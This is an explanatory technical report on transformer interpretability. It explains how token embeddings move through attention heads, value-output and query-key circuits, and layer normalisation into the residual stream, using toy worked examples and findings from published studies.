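# How token information moves through attention layers into the residual stream in transformers

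## What are token embeddings, attention heads and the residual stream?

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that compute a score for every word or word piece that could come next in a text. A transformer represents each piece of the input as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Some of these, the attention layers, carry information from the vector at one place in the text to the vector at another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, have examined this transfer closely because without it a word early in a sentence could not affect the prediction at the end.

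The usual description of the transfer comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They developed it on toy models with at most two layers and only attention, whereas a normal transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers. The algebra of a single attention head also holds in large models, but their findings about what the heads do may not apply there, because they studied only very small networks.

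### From text to vectors

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Many tokens are whole words, but a word can also be split into several tokens. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, " Ralph" with a leading space is one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph is split into two, "R" and "alph".

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example phrase "thanks for all the". The tokenizer replaces its four tokens with their index numbers in the vocabulary, say 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The model then looks up the rows with those numbers in the embedding matrix, W_E. Each row is a token's embedding, a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. Training sets these numbers along with the model's other parameters. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the vocabulary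 has about 50,000 entries and d is 768, so the matrix contains 38.6 million of the model's 124.4 million parameters, according to the online calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*.

The embedding lookup doesn't depend on context. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken. Replacing "tired" with "wide" makes "it" mean the road. The row of W_E for "it" is the same in both sentences, so the information that distinguishes the two readings has to come from other positions.

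W_E also contains no information about word order. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector to each embedding, a different one for each position. Many later models and the toy models of 2021 introduce position only inside the attention calculation, so their first layer receives just the token's row of W_E.

Embeddings in this report are row vectors, so matrices multiply them from the right, and passing x through A and then B gives xAB. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the same convention. Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, which reverses the order, so their W_O W_V is the same map as W_V W_O here.

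### The residual stream

Write x_i for the vector at position i. It starts as the embedding e_i (plus the position vector, if the model has one) and then goes through a stack of identically built blocks, anywhere from a dozen to a hundred or so. Each block makes two additions. Leaving out a normalisation step, they are:

x_i ← x_i + Attention(x_1, …, x_i)

x_i ← x_i + MLP(x_i)

Both steps add to x_i without overwriting it, so after any number of blocks, x_i equals the original embedding plus everything the attention layers and MLPs have added at that position. This running sum is the residual stream. Each token has its own, so the four-token phrase "thanks for all the" has four residual streams.

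Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" from it by multiplying x_i by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector, which stays in the sum until a later layer adds its negative. They saw hints of this kind of deletion in some MLP neurons, whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights. Deletion would make sense because the stream has limited space. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is a hundred times its number of dimensions. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) extends the reading-and-writing picture to full models by mapping the connections among all their heads, neurons and embedding matrices.

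Layer normalisation is a smaller complication than it looks. Before a layer reads x_i, this step subtracts the mean of the vector's d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset to each. One can fold everything except the division into the next matrix. The division scales the whole vector by a single number that varies by position, so it changes the vector's length but not its direction. For the first attention layer, one can also normalise every row of W_E in advance and then skip the step. This is exact when the residual stream starts as the token embedding alone, but not in GPT-2, where the divisor also depends on the position vector.

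Some newer designs replace the single stream with several parallel streams, which learned matrices mix from layer to layer. *mHC* (2025) develops this approach, called "hyper-connections", and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) applies interpretability methods to such streams. The mixing moves an embedding between streams, so the plain sum above would need revising. The ordinary residual connection is still a fundamental design element of large language models, as *mHC* notes.

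### Inside an attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer of 2017 had a width of 512 and eight heads per layer, and each head worked with vectors of only 64 numbers. To compute its output at position i, a head takes three steps:

1. For every position j that it can see, multiply the stream by the value matrix W_V. This gives a short value vector, v_j = x_j W_V.
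2. Average the value vectors using the attention pattern, a set of weights a_ij that sum to one: r_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j.
3. Multiply the average by the output matrix W_O, which brings it back to width d. The result, r_i W_O, goes into the stream at position i.

In a language model that works from left to right, a head can see its own position and earlier ones, never later ones. Suppose that a first-layer head at "the" gives weight 0.7 to "thanks" and 0.1 to each of the four-token phrase's other members, itself included. Ignoring normalisation and position vectors, it then adds this to the stream at "the":

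0.7 e_thanks W_V W_O + 0.1 e_for W_V W_O + 0.1 e_all W_V W_O + 0.1 e_the W_V W_O

The attention weights are scalars, so the averaging can happen before, between or after the two matrix multiplications with the same result. W_V and W_O always occur together with nothing nonlinear between them, so the single d × d matrix W_OV = W_V W_O, called the value-output product or OV circuit, can replace them. Everything the head sends passes through the short value vector, which limits how much of an embedding can get through.

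The weights come from a different pair of matrices. The head multiplies the stream at "the" by W_Q to get a query, and the stream at each visible position by W_K to get a key. The score for a pair of positions is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length. A softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, turns them into weights that sum to one. These two matrices also combine:

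score(i, j) = x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T / √d_head

d_head is the length of the query and key vectors (64 in the original transformer), and W_QK = W_Q W_K^T is the query-key product, or QK circuit. Rotary position encoding inserts a rotation between W_Q and W_K^T that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so in models that use it, W_QK alone does not determine the score. The value-output product has no such rotation.

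Separate weights determine where a head attends and what it writes. W_QK, through the softmax, determines how much of "thanks" arrives at "the". W_OV determines what arrives, and for a given vector at "thanks" this would be the same whichever later position attended to it. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this by imagining two runs of a model, where every attention pattern is recorded in the first run and the model is forced to use those patterns in the second. With the patterns fixed, an attention-only model is a linear function of its input tokens, normalisation aside.

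The separation also produces mistakes. Suppose a single head in a one-layer model helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". From either "in" or "at", the head attends back to "keep" and writes the same output, which raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". It therefore also raises the scores of the wrong completions, "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers found that such errors were common in the weights of their one-layer models.

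Textbooks usually present a layer with several heads a little differently. They concatenate the averages r from all the heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. This comes to the same thing as adding up separate heads. Cut the large matrix into horizontal blocks, one for each head, and the rules of matrix multiplication give:

[r(1), r(2), …] W_O = r(1) W_O(1) + r(2) W_O(2) + …

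For example, if two heads have averages that are single numbers, 2 and 3, and the output matrix has rows (1, 0) and (4, 5), concatenating the averages and multiplying by the matrix gives (14, 15). Multiplying each average by its own row gives (2, 0) and (12, 15), which also add up to (14, 15). Programmers prefer the concatenated form because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones. They also usually keep W_V and W_O separate for speed when running a model, and multiply them together for analysis.

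*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), mentions a variant of this design called grouped-query attention, which Meta's Llama 3 uses. In this variant, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, but each head still has its own block of the output matrix, and so its own W_OV.

### The MLP and the next-token scores

After the attention layer has added its output, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feedforward layer) takes its turn. It multiplies the stream by a matrix W_in, applies a simple nonlinear function g to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix:

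MLP(x_i) = g(x_i W_in) W_out

The outputs of g are the neurons. In the original transformer, g was ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Because of g, W_in and W_out can't be merged into a single matrix as W_V and W_O can, which is much of the reason the 2021 paper left out MLPs. The paper called this omission a major weakness. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer's layers. In GPT-2 small, they have 56.7 million parameters and attention has 28.3 million.

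The formula involves only one position, so the MLP at "the" receives the vector at "the" and nothing from "thanks", "for" or "all". Layer normalisation and the final step that produces the scores also work on one vector at a time. Attention is the only operation in the model that takes input from more than one position. Without attention, the prediction after "the" could depend only on "the" and perhaps its place in the text. At best, the model could learn which tokens tend to follow "the" in general.

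After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the last position by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column per vocabulary item. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model predicts well, "fish" gets one of the highest. GPT-2 reuses W_E, transposed, as its unembedding matrix. In the lower layers, the stream at "the" mostly represents the current token, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, and at the top it usually represents the next one. Because the final vector is a sum, the logits can be split into a contribution from each component that wrote to it, which makes it possible to trace separate paths through the model.

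### Features and sparse autoencoders

A feature, roughly, is something in a model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input, such as "this token is a colour word" or "this text is in French". Researchers mostly look for features as directions in activation space rather than as single neurons, because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. Single coordinates of the residual stream are even less promising, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. A feature is then a direction, or a unit that reads one, and its strength is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. Barez and colleagues define features more broadly, allowing shapes other than straight lines, but they also require a causal effect, meaning that turning a feature up or down should change the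 model's behaviour in the matching way. They also warn that finding a direction that makes a model refuse requests, for example, does not show that the model represents refusal only there.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to find such directions automatically. It takes an activation vector x from the model under study, computes a list of feature activations f = ReLU(x W_enc + b_enc), usually many times longer than x, and rebuilds x as f W_dec + b_dec. Training penalises the rebuilding error and, in the classic version, the sum of the activations, so that only a few features are active on any one token. Each row of W_dec is then one feature's direction, and x is approximately a weighted sum of a few of these rows. The SAE doesn't name the features, so people or other language models look at the texts on which a feature is most active and try to say what they have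 in common. By mid-2024, researchers had applied SAEs to models with billions of parameters. The rebuilt vector never quite matches the original, and the failure modes Barez and colleagues list include features that never become active and features that change when one retrains the SAE from a different random start.

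## By which paths does a token's embedding enter the residual stream?

After the first attention layer, one short formula covers every path by which a token's embedding can reach a position.

### The first attention layer

Take a model without position vectors, biases or layer normalisation. Adding the outputs of all the heads h to the embedding at position i gives

x_i = e_i + Σ_h Σ_j a_ij(h) e_j W_OV(h)

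Here j runs from the first position up to i. Splitting off the case j = i gives three kinds of term:

- e_i, the direct path, where the embedding stays in place and no matrix touches it
- Σ_h a_ii(h) e_i W_OV(h), from heads attending to their own position
- Σ_h Σ_j<i a_ij(h) e_j W_OV(h), from heads attending elsewhere

With the attention weights held fixed, x_i is linear in the embeddings, so adding a vector δ to e_j at an earlier position j changes x_i by Σ_h a_ij(h) δ W_OV(h). In a real run, the weights also depend on the embeddings, so replacing a token changes both the vector that the heads move from its position and the attention weights at every position that can attend to it.

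Suppose embeddings have only three numbers:

cat = (2, 1, 0), dog = (2, −1, 0), the = (0, 1, 0)

The model has one head, which reads coordinate 1 and writes it to coordinate 3. Its W_V is a column (1, 0, 0), its W_O is a row (0, 0, 1), and their product W_OV is a 3 × 3 matrix with a 1 in row 1, column 3 and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the embeddings by W_OV gives (0, 0, 2) for "cat", (0, 0, 2) for "dog" and (0, 0, 0) for "the".

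In the text "cat the", let the second position attend 0.75 to "cat" and 0.25 to itself. Its stream becomes

(0, 1, 0) + 0.75 (0, 0, 2) + 0.25 (0, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1.5)

The first position can only see itself, so it attends to "cat" with weight 1 and ends up at (2, 1, 2).

If the input is "dog the" and the attention weights are the same, the second position also ends up at (0, 1, 1.5). "Cat" and "dog" differ only in coordinate 2, which this head doesn't read, so they can't be told apart from the vector at "the". A head that read coordinate 2 would write 1 after "cat" and −0.5 after "dog". The information a trained W_OV lets through depends on its spectrum.

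The head also adds the tokens' contributions together and writes only the sum. "Cat dog the" with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 again gives (0, 1, 1.5). Real heads have more dimensions, but they too write only the sum.

### From paths to predictions

In a one-layer model without MLPs, the stream goes straight to the unembedding matrix W_U. Multiplying out gives the next-token scores as a sum over the same paths:

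logits at i = e_i W_U + Σ_h Σ_j a_ij(h) e_j W_OV(h) W_U

Elhage and colleagues use path expansion to rewrite a product of layers as a sum in which each term corresponds to a path from an input token to the output. The direct path alone is equivalent to a model without attention, which can at best approximate the log-probabilities of token pairs. In models with other paths, the direct path often helps predict pairs that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

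Each head's path is a table with one row and one column per vocabulary item. For a vocabulary of about 50,000, the table has roughly 2.5 billion entries, so having the exact formula doesn't make a model easy to interpret.

An MLP limits how far this can go. The inputs to its neurons are still linear in the embeddings:

e_i W_in + Σ_h Σ_j a_ij(h) e_j W_OV(h) W_in

For any neuron in the first MLP, we can list how much each token raises or lowers the neuron's input when the token is at the current position, and how much it does so when head h attends to it. After the nonlinear function g is applied, these contributions no longer add up separately.

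### Position vectors, biases and layer normalisation

GPT-2 has all three of these complications. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) rewrites GPT-2's first attention layer exactly, with all three included.

Position vectors are the easiest to account for. Each term containing e_j gains a matching term containing the position vector p_j. For example, a head that carries "cat" from position 5 also carries a transformed copy of p_5.

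GPT-2 also adds learned constants, or biases, to its queries, keys, values and attention outputs. The value bias b_V looks as if it should depend on the attention pattern, but the weights sum to one:

Σ_j a_ij b_V W_O = b_V W_O

All the value and output biases combine into one vector, which the layer adds at every position of every text, so it contains no information about the tokens. The key bias has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every score in a softmax, which doesn't change its output. The query bias, however, makes some tokens attract more attention regardless of which token is attending.

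Layer normalisation takes a little more work. For a row vector it is

LN(x) = (x / σ(x)) (I − (1/d) 1ᵀ1) diag(γ) + β

where σ(x) is the standard deviation, 1 is a row of ones, γ is the gain and β the offset. The matrix in the middle subtracts the mean. Folding everything except the division into W_V and its bias gives

W_V′ = (I − (1/d) 1ᵀ1) diag(γ) W_V

b_V′ = β W_V + b_V

The same trick works for queries and keys. Write W_OV′ for W_V′ W_O, c for the constant vector that the biases add up to, and σ_j for the standard deviation of e_j + p_j. The stream after GPT-2's first attention layer is then

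x_i = e_i + p_i + Σ_h Σ_j a_ij(h) ((e_j + p_j) / σ_j) W_OV′(h) + c

The division applies only to what the heads carry. The embedding on the direct path keeps its original length, because GPT-2 normalises the copy that a layer reads, not the stream itself.

The effect of σ_j is visible even in the toy example. With a gain of one and an offset of zero, normalisation changes the first coordinate of "cat" from 2 to 1.22, that of "dog" from 2 to 1.34, and that of "the" from 0 to −0.71. The same head with the same attention weights now produces (0, 1, 0.74) for "cat the" and (0, 1, 0.83) for "dog the". The result now depends on coordinate 2, through the mean and the standard deviation. This effect is much larger with three coordinates than in GPT-2, where any one of the 768 coordinates barely changes the mean or the standard deviation.

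In GPT-2, the embeddings of rare tokens have higher variance than those of common ones (the rank correlation between variance and frequency is −0.63). Kamoda and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation almost equalises the lengths of all token embeddings, so rare tokens' embeddings are no longer much longer than others when they reach the attention heads. The position vectors have nearly constant variance, except for the first, which is very high, and the last, which is very low. The first position's high variance makes the divisor large, which shrinks the embedding of the first token in the text before it reaches the heads.

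Several newer designs remove parts of this formula. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 don't use biases in their linear layers. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalisation that, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. In a model that uses RMSNorm and rotary position encoding and has no biases, the real first layer differs from the plain formula only by the gain and a divisor that depends on the token alone.

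### Heads that read what other heads wrote

A head in the second attention layer reads streams that already contain other heads' output. Let g be such a head and b_ij its attention pattern, and leave out the MLP between the layers. Substituting the first-layer formula into the head's output gives

Σ_j b_ij e_j W_OV(g) + Σ_h Σ_j Σ_k b_ij a_jk(h) e_k W_OV(h) W_OV(g)

The first sum has the same form as in the first layer. The second contains embeddings that have moved twice, from k to j through head h, then from j to i through head g. Each of these embeddings is scaled by the product of the two attention weights and transformed by the product of the two heads' matrices.

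Suppose the toy text is extended to "cat the sat", and a second-layer head at "sat" attends 0.8 to "the" and reads coordinate 3. It gets 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 from "the", all of which came from "cat", even if the head gives no attention to the position of "cat". If the head read coordinate 1 instead, it would get nothing from "the". The first head wrote only to coordinate 3, so the product of the two W_OV matrices would be zero.

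Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition, and they call a chained pair of heads a virtual attention head. To estimate from the weights how much two heads compose, one can calculate

‖W_OV(h) W_OV(g)‖ / (‖W_OV(h)‖ ‖W_OV(g)‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the second head writes coordinate 3 to coordinate 2, the ratio is 1. If it reads coordinate 1, the ratio is 0.

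The number of chains grows quickly. Two attention-only layers with 12 heads each have one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair. To test whether the pairs mattered in a small trained model, Elhage and colleagues ran it several times on the same text, reusing the attention patterns from the first run. In the second run, they stored the heads' outputs instead of adding them to the stream, so only the direct path affected the prediction. In the third, they added the stored outputs to the stream, which included the single-head paths but no chains. Comparing the prediction error across runs showed how much paths of each length contributed.

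In their two-layer model the chains contributed little. They suspected that chains matter more in larger models, where a useful operation might take two steps. For instance, they often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and two one-back heads in sequence produce the same effect. This is speculation, and the experiment covered only one small model.

A carried embedding can also change where a later head attends. The best-known case is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. In a text like "cat sat … cat", it raises the score of "sat" as the next token. It needs help from a previous-token head, which is a head that attends mostly one position back:

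1. In the first layer, the previous-token head at "sat" attends to "cat" and adds e_cat W_OV(p) to the stream there, where p stands for this head.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a key for the position of "sat". The key now includes e_cat W_OV(p) W_K.
3. At the second "cat", the induction head's query includes e_cat W_Q. The score between the two positions therefore contains the term e_cat W_Q (e_cat W_OV(p) W_K)ᵀ / √d_head, and after training this kind of term is large when both sides have the same token.
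4. The head attends to "sat" and copies it, raising its score as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues call steps 1 to 3 K-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head's key. In Q-composition, it enters the second head's query instead. Neither can be written as a product of W_OV matrices with a combined attention pattern, because the carried embedding goes through the softmax.

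A test of the explanation used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still found the right positions, although random tokens offer no clues about which token usually follows which. When the current token hasn't occurred before, these heads attend to the special token at the start of the text and contribute almost nothing.

Partly because of a software bug, the original paper reported that only one first-layer head composed significantly with the second layer. The corrected diagram confirmed the role of the previous-token head but showed that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

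A later head can use the copy of "cat" at the position of "sat" as a label to find "sat", so the copy can be useful without directly affecting the next-token scores. The previous-token head's attention pattern alone doesn't reveal this use, because it shows only that the head attends one token back.

### Why attention weights don't measure transfer

A head writes a_ij x_j W_OV for position j, so the size of that contribution depends on both the attention weight a_ij and the length of the transformed vector x_j W_OV. In the toy example, "the" gets a weight of 0.25 but contributes (0, 0, 0) because its transformed vector is zero, and raising the weight to 0.99 would not change that.

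Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring that product, ‖a_ij f(x_j)‖, where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O. They applied it to 992 Wikipedia passages in BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in hidden words and can attend in both directions. Within a typical head, the standard deviation of ‖f(x)‖ was 22% of its mean, so for most tokens the attention weight was a reasonable guide to the size of the contribution.

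For some tokens, attention weights were a very poor measure of what a head writes. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads give very large weights to the separator token that ends each paragraph, and that changing these weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this token's transformed vectors are small, and smallest where the weights are largest, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its transformed vector, ‖f(x)‖, was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for attention weights. BERT thus reduces the contribution of common words mostly through shorter transformed vectors, which an attention map doesn't show.

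They also tested the measure in a German-to-English translation model, using attention to guess which German word corresponds to each English one and comparing the guesses with human annotations. Using weights alone, the best layer had an error rate of 29.8%. Using ‖a f(x)‖ reduced this modestly, to 25.0%. The older alignment programs fast_align and GIZA++ had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

Current language models also give large attention weights to some tokens that contribute little. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink by this mismatch between weight and contribution. In left-to-right models the sink is usually the first token. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compares value vectors in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, and reports that the sink's value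 vector has a median length between 0.05 and 0.30 times that of a typical value vector in the same head.

Because the weights sum to one, a head has no way to attend to nothing. Attending to a position with a tiny value vector achieves nearly the same result. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which is about language models that generate text by diffusion, gives the reason in one line. By the triangle inequality,

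‖Σ_j a_ij v_j‖ ≤ Σ_j a_ij ‖v_j‖

If most of the weight falls on short vectors, the sum must be short too, and the layer leaves the stream almost unchanged.

### How large is the transfer compared with the direct path?

A 2021 follow-up by Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, compared what heads bring in from other positions with what a position keeps of its own vector, either through the direct path or through heads that attend from the position to itself. BERT normalises after adding the attention output to the stream, so the division in layer normalisation also affects the direct path. The output still splits exactly into one part per source, because all the parts are divided by the same number.

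They defined a mixing ratio as the length of the part from other positions divided by the sum of that length and the length of the position's own part. The averages below cover all layers of BERT-base and of RoBERTa-base, a similar model from Facebook.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the vectors that heads write | 85.2% | 84.4% |
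| The same, plus the skip connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Including the skip connection makes by far the largest difference to the estimated share of a position's vector that comes from other positions. The vector already there is usually several times longer than what attention adds from other positions, although attention weights alone would suggest that nearly everything comes from elsewhere. An earlier method assumed that attention and the skip connection contribute equally, which puts the share just below 50%, also far too high. The share varies widely between tokens, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. Its average is higher in smaller models, at 37% in the smallest version of BERT and 15% in BERT-large.

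These percentages may not carry over to models like GPT-2. BERT's training input is mostly unmasked words, which, as Kobayashi and colleagues point out, the model only has to reproduce. This favours keeping the original vector. A left-to-right model has to turn the vector for "the" into a prediction of the next word. The ratio also covers only one attention block at a time. Beyond the first layer, a position's "own" vector already includes information from its neighbours, so 18.8% understates how much of a late vector came from other positions.

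*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the same kind of measurement to MLP layers. Other measures leave out W_O. Elhage and colleagues scale attention patterns by the length of the value vector, ‖v_j‖, and *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) scores whole heads by the average length of their output before W_O. Comparing heads this way is risky because multiplying a head's W_V by ten and dividing its W_O by ten would raise its score tenfold without changing the model's behavior. The 2026 paper also measures the causal effect of individual heads by setting their outputs to zero, which avoids this problem.

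Even with W_O included, length is an incomplete measure because vectors can cancel. If a head attends equally to two tokens and writes (0, 0, 2) for one and (0, 0, −2) for the other, each has a weighted length of 1, but their sum is zero. *Contribution Weights* (2026) proposes a projection-based score that accounts for direction as well as weight and length. Direction matters for sinks too. In the five models above, the sink's value vector points slightly away from the others, so its small contribution slightly offsets theirs.

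None of these measures accounts for how later computation uses a token's contribution. In the toy model, the 1.5 that "cat" adds at "the" is the entire value of coordinate 3, but it would not affect the prediction if every later matrix read only coordinates 1 and 2.

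## What does the value-output product do to an embedding?

A head in a trained model, like the toy head above, reads only part of each embedding, and the shapes of W_V and W_O limit the size of that part.

### Rank and singular vectors

GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, each with a 768 × 64 value matrix and a 64 × 768 output matrix. Their product, W_OV, is 768 × 768, but its rank is at most 64 because everything the head carries passes through a value vector of 64 numbers. Within the 768-dimensional stream, a subspace of at least 704 dimensions has no effect on what the head writes, and the output always lies in the same 64-dimensional subspace. For an embedding that points in a random direction, the part a head can read has about 29% of the embedding's length (the square root of 64/768). Elhage and colleagues put the usual ratio of head size to stream width between 1/10 and 1/100.

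The singular value decomposition shows which dimensions get through. It writes the matrix as a sum of at most 64 terms,

W_OV = Σ_k s_k u_kᵀ v_k

where the u_k are row vectors of length one, all perpendicular to each other, and so are the v_k. The s_k are positive numbers called singular values. Applied to an embedding, this gives

e W_OV = Σ_k s_k (e · u_k) v_k

For each k, the head reads the component of e along u_k, multiplies it by s_k, and writes the result along v_k. Any part of e that is perpendicular to every u_k does not affect the output. The toy head has one nonzero singular value, 1, with u = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 0, 1). "Cat" and "dog" differ by (0, 2, 0), which is perpendicular to u, so the head produces the same output for both.

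It's important to decompose the product W_V W_O rather than either matrix alone, because replacing the two matrices with W_V M and M⁻¹ W_O, for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M, leaves the product unchanged. The individual numbers in a value vector therefore have no fixed meaning.

Singular values can still mislead, because they don't reflect which vectors actually occur. If embeddings hardly vary along u_k, the head writes nearly the same thing along v_k for every token, however large s_k is. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each direction by how much the model's activations vary along it, and uses this weighting to compare heads in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Most heads in the model's second attention layer attend to the previous token to some extent, which raises the question of whether they all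 carry the same part of that token's vector.

These heads read from subspaces that overlap about as much as random subspaces would, or slightly less, and write to subspaces that overlap about as much as random ones, or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the effects, which come from one layer of one small model, as very weak. They suggest that several heads together can read more of the previous token than one head could. This is at least arithmetically possible, since GPT-2 small's 12 heads of 64 dimensions could together read all 768 dimensions of the stream if they all attended to the same position.

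### Testing a head for copying

A head's table from the path expansion, W_E W_OV W_U, shows how the head affects predictions. Each row stands for an attended token and each column for a possible next token.

Elhage and colleagues looked at the largest entries of these tables in one-layer models and found that most heads use a large part of their capacity for copying. When such a head attends to a token, it raises that token's score and, to a lesser extent, the scores of similar tokens. Some heads also copy words that the tokenizer can split in more than one way. When " Ralph" has occurred earlier and the current token is "R", such a head attends to " Ralph" and raises the score of "alph". Other large entries don't involve copying. With "Israel" earlier in the text and "K" as the current token, a head raises the score of "nes", which continues "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

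Reading the largest entries gives examples and no overall picture. For a summary, Elhage and colleagues turned to eigenvalues. Let M be the table and z a row of weights, one for each vocabulary item. Then z is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ if

zM = λz

If the head attends to this weighted mixture of tokens, the next-token scores change by the same mixture multiplied by λ. For example, suppose z is positive for plural nouns and negative for singular ones. If λ is positive, attending to plurals raises the scores of plurals and lowers those of singulars. A narrower z might cover only the different capitalisations of one word.

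The nonzero eigenvalues of M are the same as those of W_O W_U W_E W_V, which for GPT-2 small is a 64 × 64 matrix. Computing them from this smaller matrix takes less work than computing them from M.

Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, write the resulting copying score as

Σ λ / Σ |λ|

The score is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, plus many complex ones, so its score should be close to zero. In a one-layer model from the 2021 paper, 10 of 12 heads were clearly copying by the eigenvalue test, which matched what the researchers saw when they read the tables.

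Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying, but they don't prove it. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and a head whose table has the rows

A: (−1, 2)

B: (−3, 4)

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the head gets a perfect score. Yet attending to A lowers A's score by 1 and raises B's by 2. This can happen because the eigenvectors aren't perpendicular. The eigenvalues determine the average effect of a token on its own score, but not the effect for each token. Those effects are the diagonal entries, and their sum equals the sum of the eigenvalues (here −1 + 4 = 1 + 2).

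Elhage and colleagues considered measuring copying by reading the diagonal directly, or by counting how often a token raises its own score more than any other token's. They weren't convinced that either measure was fully robust, partly because "copying" has no sharp definition. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps in choosing a pronoun or verb form, rather than copying the words themselves.

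### Negative eigenvalues and deletion

A negative eigenvalue of M means that a group of tokens lowers its own scores when the head attends to it. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) mentions one example, "Negative Name Mover Heads", which reduce the score of the name that correctly completes a sentence. Bhargav and Gu found strongly negative scores throughout the last layer of a small model that continues sequences of numbers. The heads in that layer attend to positions whose vectors resemble the current one and subtract those vectors. Bhargav and Gu think this corrects an overestimate by the first layer.

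Deletion from the residual stream is a separate matter, and to look for it one needs the eigenvalues of W_OV itself, without the embedding and unembedding matrices. Suppose z W_OV = λz with a negative λ, and the stream at some position contains z. If the head at that position attends to itself with weight a, the stream there ends up with

z + aλz = (1 + aλ) z

With a = 0.8 and λ = −1.25, nothing of z remains. This cancellation requires the position to attend to itself. A head that attends to another position subtracts that position's component from the current position and leaves the original in place.

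Elhage and colleagues noticed some heads with large negative eigenvalues that attend mostly to the current token. As with the MLP neurons mentioned earlier, they treat this only as a hint that these heads delete information. They add that the heads might delete information only in certain contexts, in which case they would do more than routine cleanup.

Layer normalisation makes complete deletion harder than the formula implies. The head reads a copy of the stream divided by σ, so the factor becomes 1 + aλ/σ, which is zero only if aλ happens to equal −σ. A single head of GPT-2 small could also delete at most 64 dimensions. In the first layer, a head would be deleting part of the token's own embedding, and that part would no longer reach later layers by the direct path.

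### Carrying a token without predicting it

The copying score only concerns next-token predictions, so a head can carry a token's identity perfectly and still score zero. For example, the toy head's singular value is 1, but all three of its eigenvalues are zero because it never writes to the direction it reads. If W_U ignored coordinate 3, the head's whole table would be zero as well, but a later layer could still use coordinate 3 to distinguish whether the head had attended to "cat" or "the". The previous-token head in an induction circuit likewise writes a label that a second-layer head reads.

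The stream seems to have room for such labels. Elhage and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the embeddings and unembeddings of wide models and found that both were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the other dimensions free for heads and MLPs to use.

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) show that a head needs little to carry a token's identity. They generated sequences from an alphabet of 65 characters. Most characters followed two-character statistics from Shakespeare, but within each sequence, each of a few "trigger" characters was always followed by the same character, which changed from one sequence to the next. To predict that character, a model has to look up what followed the trigger earlier in the sequence. A standard two-layer transformer with one head per layer was right more than 95% of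 the time, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model.

They then simplified the two-layer model by freezing many of its matrices at their random starting values, including the embeddings, the unembeddings, and both W_V and W_O in the first layer. Training changed only the second layer's W_O, the matrices that determine attention, and, in some runs, a final linear layer. The model still learned the task almost perfectly.

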